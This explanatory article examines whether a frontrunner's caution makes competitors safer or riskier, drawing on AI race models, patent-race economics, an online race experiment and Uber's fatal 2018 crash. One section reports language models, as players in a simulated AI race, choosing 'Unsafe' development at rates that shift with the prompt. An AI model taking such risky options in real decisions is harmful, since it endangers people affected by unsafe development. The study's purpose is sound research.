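# How a frontrunner's caution affects the safety of its trailing competitors

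## Two predictions about a careful leader

When several companies develop the same risky technology, the one with the most advanced version at a given time is the frontrunner, or leader, and the others are its trailing competitors, or followers. The lead is the distance, in time or capability, between the leader and the next company. Caution is a costly step the leader takes to reduce harm, such as slowing down, keeping a product off the market, spending more on safety or binding itself to a strict rule. Caution may well make the leader's own product safer, but people disagree about how it affects the safety of the followers' products.

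One prediction is that caution spreads. The leader shows that a safer product is feasible, customers and regulators start to expect as much from everyone, and a follower that falls short loses business or provokes a stricter law. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has popularized the phrase "race to the top" for this effect. The opposite prediction is that caution leaves an opening for less careful companies. The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, reasons that precautions take time and money, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. He expects that if the leading AI companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would adopt riskier strategies.

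Both predictions can be right about the same pair of companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero to full speed. Meanwhile, a safety threshold (roughly, what researchers and institutions know how to handle) rises at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. In equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the risk of disaster is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race at full speed. If the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, so the same two firms could settle into either.

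The question became a practical dispute in November 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander argued against what he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a safety-minded company must stop even if it expects the race to go on without it. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander worries that this ruins the fallback plan for a world with no global pause. In that plan, as described in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the careful companies accelerate, build as large a lead as they can, spend it on safety work, and release their system just before a less careful rival would overtake them. *Contra Scott on SURA* argues that in practice this amounts to an open bid for dominance. Mowshowitz thinks reasonable forms of unilateral stopping probably help even the fallback plan, though he is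 unsure whether they help or hurt it.

### What caution costs the leader

Much of this disagreement is about the lead, which some kinds of caution barely affect. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes "safety progress", the ability to develop new capabilities safely, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A company can fund safety progress without losing its lead, but restraint puts that lead at risk.

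Slower development shrinks a leader's lead, though perhaps by less than one would guess. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that divide their computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. A company that puts half its computing power into capability research takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a quarter of its computing power, it takes 22.1 months, so a rival that kept to the old pace would gain about four months. The delay is modest because the company's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does, so a slower company has more of it when it reaches each later stage. These figures are scenario inputs, not estimates of any real company, and the same restraint would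 cause a longer delay where resources grow more slowly.

A company can also limit in advance how much it loses by pausing. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) defends a pause that ends if it does not lead others to pause. During the pause, the company moves its staff to products and to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

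Withholding a finished product is different, because the company can keep developing internally. It gives up revenue and the chance to be first on the market, but it keeps its lead in capability and may even extend it without rivals seeing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals learn of a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, since the firm can get further ahead before they respond.

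A leader can also keep its lead if it spends more on safety without slowing down, provided the money or chips don't come from development. In Gan's model, a company could use chips that would otherwise serve its customers. But this kind of caution lowers the risk less than slowing down does. With every company racing, a rule that raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 53.6 percent. If every company kept to the same slower pace, the chance would fall to 4.1 percent.

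Publishing a binding rule uses up almost none of a company's lead at first. It uses up more only if the company reaches the danger that the rule describes and then holds back. The company may also rewrite the rule before that happens. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its 2023 promise to delay dangerous development, according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026).

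### What followers can do in reply

A follower can copy all or part of the leader's cautious step. It can free-ride, continuing as before while benefiting from what the leader's caution produces, such as published safety research or greater public trust in the industry. It can speed up while the leader holds back. Or it can cut safety by dropping tests and safeguards. Speeding up and cutting safety often go together, but a company can move faster by hiring more engineers while keeping all its tests, or drop tests only to save money.

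Copying is easy to misread because a company can repeat the leader's words without changing its conduct, and only conduct is safety behavior. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Later that month six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact that formalizes industry self-regulation, with outside evaluators and board oversight. Gan points out that it has no penalties and no limit on speed, and in his model it does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Some of the signatories may have slowed down anyway, but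 their signatures are not evidence that they did.

Free riding is also hard to see because it looks the same as indifference from outside. A follower that adds no safeguards may be relying on the leader's, or it may never have meant to add any.

A company can cut safety without anyone deciding to be reckless. Some AI companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to that already posed by competitors' models. The Centre for the Governance of AI warns in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a company may find each small increase in risk acceptable and that these increases can accumulate.

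### Strategic complements and substitutes

Economists call care a strategic complement if a company's best response to more care by a competitor is to take more care itself, and a strategic substitute if its best response is to take less.

Suppose that customers compare products for safety. The follower's profits might then look like this (the figures in both tables are invented):

| | Follower careful | Follower careless |
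|---|---|---|
| **Leader careful** | 6 | 4 |
| **Leader careless** | 3 | 5 |

If the leader is careful, a careless follower loses customers and earns 4, while a careful one earns 6. If the leader is careless, customers have no safer product to compare the follower's with, so care adds to the follower's costs without any benefit, and it earns 3 instead of 5. The follower does best by matching the leader, which makes care a strategic complement.

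Now suppose that most of the market goes to whoever arrives first, and that a serious accident would hurt every company:

| | Follower careful | Follower careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader careful** | 4 | 7 |
| **Leader careless** | 3 | 2 |

The follower can overtake a careful leader by rushing, which earns it 7, compared with 4 for taking care. A careless leader is too far ahead to catch, so rushing only adds to the danger of an accident, and the follower earns 3 by taking care and 2 by rushing. With these payoffs, care is a strategic substitute, meaning that the follower does best by doing the opposite of the leader.

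Real cases are seldom this simple. A well-known race model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues has the complement pattern in its harmful direction. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, a company that cuts safety improves its chance of winning, which encourages its competitors to cut theirs. Judging by marginal risk could create a similar link in the beneficial direction. If the leader keeps a dangerous product off the market, the same product from a follower counts as a larger increase in danger, so the follower's own rule may prevent its release.

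Gan's result is milder. When one company adopts the slower pace that would be best for all of them jointly, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way. He adds that under other ways of dividing the prize, they need not reinforce its restraint at all. A slowdown could also affect safety by shrinking the lead. In the model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidies that bring competitors closer together lead them to cut corners when safety greatly reduces performance. A leader that slows down also narrows the gap, but by choice and without a subsidy, so the result applies only by analogy. Still, it suggests that a leader's slowdown could make the whole contest less safe even if no follower set out to exploit it.

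### Who must approve the product

The law limits which of these replies a follower can make. It sets a legal minimum, which is the safety evidence or measures every company must have before it may sell its product. Self-driving cars, medicines and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) differ widely in how high that minimum is and who checks it.

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet minimum performance standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A self-driving car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can therefore reach the road without federal approval of its driving software, although some states require permits. A car that doesn't meet the standards, for instance because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption. Companies used to wait years for one, and NHTSA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy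 Streamlines Exemption Process* announced a faster procedure. NHTSA is also rewriting the standards, which may make individual exemptions unnecessary.

In the United States, no company may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence from human trials and approved it. A follower can hurry its trials, but it cannot respond to a leader's caution by selling an untested drug. In this industry, a leader's example therefore matters mainly for what companies do beyond what the regulator requires.

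Frontier AI has no settled oversight arrangement. Before 2026, American labs generally decided for themselves whether to release their models to the public. A US executive order of June 2026 created a framework for overseeing advanced models, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) objected that the order failed to make it mandatory. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the result as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered.

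### Whether the leader's caution was the cause

A reckless company trailing a careful leader is, on its own, weak evidence that the leader's caution gives rivals an opening to gain ground by taking risks. Uber was trailing Waymo when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A company in that position may take risks for reasons unrelated to the leader's caution. It may take them simply because it is behind, its culture may have been careless from the start, or the law may have been too lax.

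In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed, even in the equilibrium with restraint. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's capability, so a follower adds none by catching up, and its profits grow as it catches up. The leader, meanwhile, may race to a certain distance above the safety threshold and then pause. The follower would race even if the leader kept racing, but an observer who saw the leader pause and the follower race might well blame the pause. The observer would also miss, at first, the pause's good effect, which is that both firms hold back once they are level, unless they are already too far above the threshold.

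Companies may likewise appear to copy a leader when one event has alarmed them all. The AI companies that endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 did so during what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. They may have been following Amodei, or reacting to the same failures that had alarmed him.

One needs to know what the follower would have done if the leader had been less careful. Nobody can observe that directly, but three checks help with any case.

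1. Did the follower know of the leader's caution? A company cannot respond to a decision it never heard about, and leaders often keep unreleased products and internal delays secret.
2. Did the follower's behavior change afterwards? If it was already cutting tests before the leader slowed down, the slowdown did not start it. A change in the right month is still only suggestive, because a new law or an accident may have come in the same month.
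3. Did similar followers facing a less careful leader act differently? If they took the same risks, the leader's caution probably made little difference.

The third check is the most informative but also the hardest to carry out. An industry has only one leader at a time, so the comparison has to be with another period or industry, which will differ in other ways too. The check also has to account for how far behind each follower was. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' positions in a simulated race affected how often they chose unsafe development. This finding comes from exploratory analyses, so it is tentative. If it holds, followers at different distances behind equally careful leaders would behave differently.

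## Why competitors take more risk when they fall behind

If followers take more risk the further back they are, they will do so whether the leader is careful or reckless. They may do so more often behind a reckless leader, since a leader that never slows down is harder to catch. The leader's caution would then affect their risk-taking mainly by changing the size of the gap.

### When only a gamble can win

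Suppose two companies are competing for a market that will go entirely to whichever is more advanced at the end. The leader has finished its work, and the follower is three steps behind with time for one more project. Careful work would certainly gain the follower two steps. A shortcut would have a 30% chance of gaining four steps and would otherwise gain none. The shortcut gains fewer steps on average (0.3 × 4 = 1.2), but it is the follower's only way to win, because careful work would leave it one step behind.

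Now suppose the leader had paused earlier, and the follower had used the time to narrow the gap to one step. Careful work would then be certain to win, while the shortcut would lose seven times out of ten. A follower five steps behind cannot win either way, so it may as well not spend the money.

| Gap before the last project | Chance of winning by careful work | Chance of winning by the shortcut | Follower's best choice |
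|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100% | 30% | Careful work |
| 3 steps | 0% | 30% | Shortcut |
| 5 steps | 0% | 0% | Give up |

A pause by the leader can therefore make the follower either more or less careful, depending on how far behind the follower starts. A follower that moves from five steps behind to three gains a reason to gamble, which it loses if the gap then shrinks to one.

A follower also has much less reason to gamble in a market where several companies can prosper. If it could finish one step behind and still keep 40 percent of the market, careful work would earn it that share for certain, while the shortcut would earn it 30 percent on average.

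In this example, the follower risks only the failure of its own project. Safety risk is different because the harm may fall on customers or bystanders. An unproven research method may endanger nobody, while skipping a safety test may save time with near certainty. The argument applies to safety only if the follower's gamble also involves doing less to prevent harm.

In *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, Cabral (2003) studies the same choice in longer races. He shows that, under certain conditions, the leader chooses a method with predictable results and the follower chooses one whose results vary widely. He compares the follower to a sports team that is behind and has nothing to lose.

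In an earlier model, from Cabral's *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), two companies with fixed budgets each choose between two lines of research. If they choose the same one, both succeed or both fail, and the gap between them stays the same. The follower can catch up only by choosing differently. A leader that is far ahead has little to gain from a longer lead and a lot to lose if the follower catches up, so it prefers to match the follower's choice, and the follower has the opposite preference. When one line of research is slightly more promising, the follower chooses it less often than the leader does, accepting worse odds of success for a chance to succeed when the leader fails. As a result, the follower falls further behind on average.

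If the leader uses a slow, careful method, a follower has some reason to try a different one, which isn't necessarily less safe. But when one line of research is much better than the others, both companies pursue it. Cabral suspects that the best strategy is much more complicated with more than two competitors.

Competitors can also take risks when the gap between them is small. In *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, Cabral and Anderson find that patient competitors play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. They also find that, under a simple condition, both competitors take risks when neither is far ahead. In the example above, a follower one step behind could win by careful work because the leader had stopped. If the leader is still moving, two nearly level companies may both take risks to get well ahead.

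These claims are hard to test on companies because outsiders seldom know how much risk a company meant to take. Weightlifters reveal this by announcing a weight before each attempt, since a heavier weight counts for more but is more likely to end in failure. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, examined 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Because an athlete's rank often changes between attempts, the researchers could compare the same person's choices at different ranks within one competition.

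The announced weights rose from first place to sixth, where athletes attempted about 1.8 kilograms more than when leading, or half the usual increase between attempts. Simpler estimates put the difference at 0.7 to 0.9 kilograms but show the same pattern. The extra weight shrank further down the ranking, and after rank 17 there was no significant difference from first place. As in the table above, those who are behind but still have a chance gamble the most. Prizes also mattered, since the announced weight rose more from third place to fourth, where the medals end, than between most other adjacent places.

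A weightlifter who gambles mainly endangers his or her own result, so the study provides little evidence about willingness to endanger others. The pattern is also not universal in sport. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* found no support for the idea that professional teams take more risk when they are behind.

### When a follower gives up

A separate theory, from the study of patent races, explains the last row of the table. In a patent race, companies spend money on research and the first to make a discovery gets most or all of the reward. A follower that is too far behind may cut its research or leave the race, which economists call the discouragement effect.

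*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, describes the starkest version, in which a patent is valuable enough to repay one company's research but not two companies'. Each company becomes more likely to make the discovery as it gains experience, and neither can work faster than the other, so the company that started first always has more experience. If both kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and from then on it would never quit. The follower foresees that it would eventually have to give up, so it quits immediately, however small the leader's head start.

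The result changes if the follower can overtake the leader. Research may have two stages, for instance, and the follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. Or each company may learn of the other's progress only after a delay, so the follower can catch up before the leader responds. In these versions, the companies compete hard while they are nearly level, and the follower drops out only when it is far behind.

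Other models let companies choose how hard to work. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. In the two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987), both companies also work harder if the follower catches up. If the leader slows down, a follower that was about to quit could therefore have a reason to stay, and the leader might then have to speed up again to keep its place. But these models are about effort, and a follower that spends more on research could also spend more on safety.

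Laboratory evidence for the discouragement effect is mixed. In Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), pairs of participants chose in each round whether to do no research, a little or a lot. In the model's equilibrium, tied companies both do a lot, while a follower two or more points behind stops and the leader does only a little. Participants roughly followed this pattern, putting in the most effort when tied, less when leading and the least when behind. *Racing with uncertainty*, an earlier experiment by Daniel Zizzo, tested Harris and Vickers's model and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind.

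Either giving up or gambling may be sensible for a company that is far behind, depending on whether it has a long shot that could still win. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) models both responses. Standard research becomes more expensive the further a company falls behind, because it has more knowledge to catch up on. A "crazy" method is less likely to succeed but costs the same at any distance. If only standard research is available, the follower puts in less effort as the gap grows. If both are available, it switches to the crazy method once it is far enough behind, and a wider gap no longer reduces its effort.

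Andrews gives the example of Bednorz and Müller, two IBM scientists in Zurich. In the 1980s, most researchers expected the next advance in superconductors to come from organic compounds, in which neither man was an expert. The two tried a different class of materials, the perovskites, and beat the temperature record by a wide margin. They were outsiders taking a gamble, but it did not endanger the public.

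### A simulated race between people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026, reports an experiment in which participants had to choose between safety and speed, unlike in the models and experiments above. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which gained 1 step, and Unsafe development, which gained 1.5. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 more points per round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, or each got 50 if they were level.

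Unsafe development could lead to a setback that wiped out all the winner's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the race's maximum risk, which was set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings.

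The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, who chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time on average. The researchers put their main hypotheses on record before collecting the data, and the results supported none of them. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices in the race. Participants chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10 percent, a condition the researchers added later.

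They then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe. In the two fullest versions of the analysis, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round was 0.640 and 0.607. These are changes in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe. Converted, they mean that the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. Someone with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have had a chance of about 65 percent after an Unsafe one. (This is for participants who were roughly level and had just played Safe themselves.)

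The evidence on position is weaker. In one version, each step behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn an even chance into 57 percent (the coefficient was -0.296 per step of lead). The p-value was 0.048, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05. In the other version, which left out the participant's first choice in the race, the coefficient was -0.238 and the p-value was 0.113, so chance could easily explain the result.

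Even the -0.296 figure applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. If the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the sign reverses, and each step the participant is ahead raises the odds of another Unsafe choice by about 19 percent. A simpler analysis that ignored these differences found that participants who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often. The paper's title greatly overstates the strength of this evidence.

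The response to rivals is more robust, but it also shrinks under the type of regression the researchers preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play than others. The coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), equivalent to a rise of about a third in the odds of Unsafe play.

Taken at face value, the two patterns have opposite effects on a careful leader's followers. Through reciprocity, the leader's Safe choices make followers more likely to choose Safe, but the further behind a follower is, the more tempted it is to choose Unsafe. By the estimates above, a participant two steps behind a rival who had just played Safe was about as likely to choose Unsafe as one who was level with a rival who had just played Unsafe. If real companies behaved like this, a leader's good example would work best on close competitors.

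No leader in the experiment had been careful throughout. Everyone started level, and the only way to get ahead was to choose Unsafe more often than the other player. Participants who were behind had therefore faced someone less careful than themselves, and some of their Unsafe choices may have been retaliation. At most, the results apply to a leader that got ahead by taking more risks and then became careful.

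The rules also encouraged Unsafe play by anyone who was losing, because only a winner could suffer a setback. A participant with no hope of catching up could collect the extra 1.4 points per round at no risk. Real trailing companies have no such protection, as Uber's fatal crash in Tempe showed. On the other hand, a setback in the game hurt only the player who caused it, whereas a real accident can hurt people who had no say in the matter.

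The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns are best treated as hypotheses for a new experiment. The researchers also warn that the coefficients do not measure cause and effect, since each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race. A better test would randomly assign participants a starting gap and a computer-controlled rival that was always Safe or always Unsafe.

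Fernández Domingos and Han also analyzed the game mathematically, allowing each player four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. It is never an equilibrium for both players to always choose Safe, because one could play Unsafe once and Safe from then on, finish half a step ahead, and take the whole prize at little risk. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to start Safe and then copy each other, which keeps the race Safe throughout. With 10 or 60 percent, both play Unsafe. A leader who is cautious unconditionally can therefore be overtaken, but this result depends heavily on the whole prize going to whoever is half a step ahead.

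### The same race with language models

In August 2026 a larger team that included both researchers repeated the race with AI language models as the players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. The humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano came close at 54 percent. GPT-5-nano (17 percent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) chose it less often, while three Gemini models chose it more often (73 to 83 percent).

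The models also differed in how much their choices depended on the rival's last move. When the researchers predicted each choice from the race's history, that move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for humans and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano. Evidently, not every capable player works out reciprocity from the rules of this game.

To test the effect of position, the researchers ran races with three to five players, using only the two GPT models. Without further instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, as the theory of gambling from behind predicts. When the prompt described the company's executive as very tolerant of risk, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent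 of the time in any position unless the prompt described the executive's attitude to risk. Pham and colleagues note that the reversal may come from the rules of the race, since a model that often plays Unsafe will often be in the lead. The same problem affects the human results.

It is also doubtful whether the models understood the game. In a comprehension test, another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time, but it worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22.2 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7 percent of the time. In a further test, the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game altered the model's choices in six comparisons when P stood for Safe but in none when Q did, though the game was the same. The seven models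 in the main comparison did not take the comprehension test and may well have understood more than Qwen did.

The team also reanalyzed the original human data and got nearly identical coefficients, including -0.295 for position, compared with -0.296 in the first paper. That rules out a calculation error, but the finding is still exploratory because no new people had played the game.

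## Uber, Waymo and the race to build self-driving cars

In early 2018 Uber was far behind Waymo in self-driving cars, and its executives considered catching up essential to the company's future. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Uber set up its own division, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015. There is good evidence that Uber felt pressure to catch up, and its fatal crash in Tempe looks like a clear example of a trailing company taking risks because it is behind. There is much less evidence that Waymo's caution contributed to that pressure.

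### The pressure on Uber

In March 2018, Uber's cars could drive about 13 miles before a human had to intervene, while Waymo's could drive nearly 5,600. The New York Times based the Uber figure on internal documents, and its reporter Daisuke Wakabayashi discussed both numbers with Cheddar after the crash. Miles per intervention is a crude measure because it depends on which roads a company chooses and how readily its drivers take over, and a company can improve its score by letting its cars continue in uncertain situations. Still, a ratio of more than 400 to 1 leaves little doubt that Waymo was ahead.

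Uber's business depended on the outcome, because a rival that no longer had to pay drivers could undercut it. Business Insider's *Waymo started a war with Uber, and it could be Uber's downfall* quotes Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, as saying that "Uber is no longer a thing" if another company was first to offer a cheaper or better service.

Kalanick was blunter in private. Waymo sued Uber for stealing trade secrets through Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's project in January 2016 and founded a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought a few months later. In December 2017, after Waymo complained, Uber gave the court scores of pages of the two men's text messages, according to Axios' *Uber releases the Travis Kalanick and Anthony Levandowski text messages* (2017). Waymo's lawyers showed some of them at the trial in February 2018. Levandowski wrote that "second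 place is first loser", and Kalanick agreed, according to *Ex-Uber CEO grilled about old texts in high-tech heist case* (2018). In another, Levandowski wanted to take "all the shortcuts we can find". CBS News reported that Kalanick didn't deny the exchanges but said he had first heard the line about second place from his high school football coach.

The messages show how the two men thought about the race. They are weaker evidence about the crash, because a shortcut does not necessarily involve safety and because both men had lost their positions by the summer of 2017. Other managers were in charge that autumn, when Uber made the decisions that mattered most in Tempe.

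Those managers had their own deadline. The heads of the self-driving division feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick, would close it. Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal emails, reported in late 2018 that the division had planned to take Khosrowshahi on a demonstration ride around April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year. In November 2017, a member of the product team asked engineers to allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end event. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply in an emergency.

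The engineers' stated reason was that a sudden maneuver might cause a crash if the person behind the wheel did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. One employee pointed out that gentler responses would also make the ride smoother. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show which motive mattered more.

Uber was also trying to drive more miles. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person, despite some employees' safety concerns. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, adds that Uber hoped to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018.

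### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. One of Uber's modified Volvos was approaching at about 44 miles per hour with the software in control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates such accidents but has no power to regulate. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the collision from the car's data.

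| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
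| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or traveling along a lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its human operators to expect jaywalkers.

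At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, it was too late to steer, and only hard braking would have avoided her. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 meters per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. If more was needed, the software suppressed braking for one second to allow time for it to rule out a false alarm or for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the force of impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

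Volvo's own emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

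That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down, including five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had done little to counter the well-known problem that people are very bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails.

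Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety without any experience of doing so. The NTSB blamed these failures on an inadequate safety culture and listed them among the contributing causes of the crash.

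The NTSB also criticized Arizona for insufficient oversight. Companies could test self-driving cars there without applying, as long as someone could take control if necessary. The state's oversight committee met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. State officials told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies. At the federal level, NHTSA only invited companies to submit a safety self-assessment, which it did not evaluate.

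Some of Uber's choices fit the theory that it was in a hurry. For example, it told the NTSB that putting one operator in each car allowed it to run more cars. Other choices had technical reasons, such as the radar interference. But Uber solved that problem within nine months of the crash by moving its own radars to a different frequency, so it could probably have solved it earlier if it had made that a priority.

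### Did Waymo's caution matter?

None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions competition, so any argument for a link to Waymo needs other evidence. The three checks at the start of this reference help sort that evidence.

Uber must have known a lot about how Waymo worked, since Levandowski had come from there. Waymo was careful in that it had tested for years before offering rides to the public. In late 2019 it still had not begun testing without a driver in California, although it was the only company with a permit to do so. But Waymo had not paused or announced that it would slow down. In 2017 it invited people in the Phoenix area, where Uber was also testing, to try its cars for free, so Uber was reacting to a rival that was getting closer to the market.

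In the autumn of 2017, Uber removed the second operator from its cars and restricted emergency maneuvers, but there is no sign that Waymo had just become more careful. Uber itself had changed first. It had a new chief executive to impress and had installed a tablet that made it easier for one person to do both jobs. Uber had also been careless earlier. Morris recounts that its cars ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016, and that the company blamed a human driver before the software turned out to be at fault.

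The third check would be to compare Uber with similar companies trailing a less careful leader, but there were none in 2018. Uber can still be compared with the other companies trailing Waymo. Morris writes that Uber's cars had failed more often, and more dramatically, than its competitors' for over a year. If Waymo's caution had been enough to make followers reckless, the other companies' records should have been closer to Uber's. The difference points to something particular to Uber, perhaps its management or its greater fear of losing its existing business.

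A less careful Waymo probably would not have made Uber safer. If Waymo had launched a commercial service in 2016, the outcome Kalanick dreaded would have been closer, and Uber would probably have felt more pressure to take shortcuts. But if Waymo had taken the market quickly, Uber might have given up on self-driving cars and never tested in Tempe. Khosrowshahi was reportedly considering closing the division anyway. Waymo's slow pace may therefore have kept Uber in the race, which is a much weaker claim than that it made Uber careless.

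### When risk-takers change employers

A leader's caution could make a follower less careful even if the follower pays no attention to what the leader does. People who find the leader too slow may resign and join the follower, which would leave the leader with a more careful workforce and the follower with a less careful one, though neither company planned this.

Levandowski is the obvious candidate because, unlike Uber's managers, he had seen Google's caution from the inside. While he was still at Google, he wrote to its cofounder Larry Page to complain that the self-driving team was moving too slowly because of "risk aversion and lack of urgency". Within months of leaving, he was running Uber's self-driving program.

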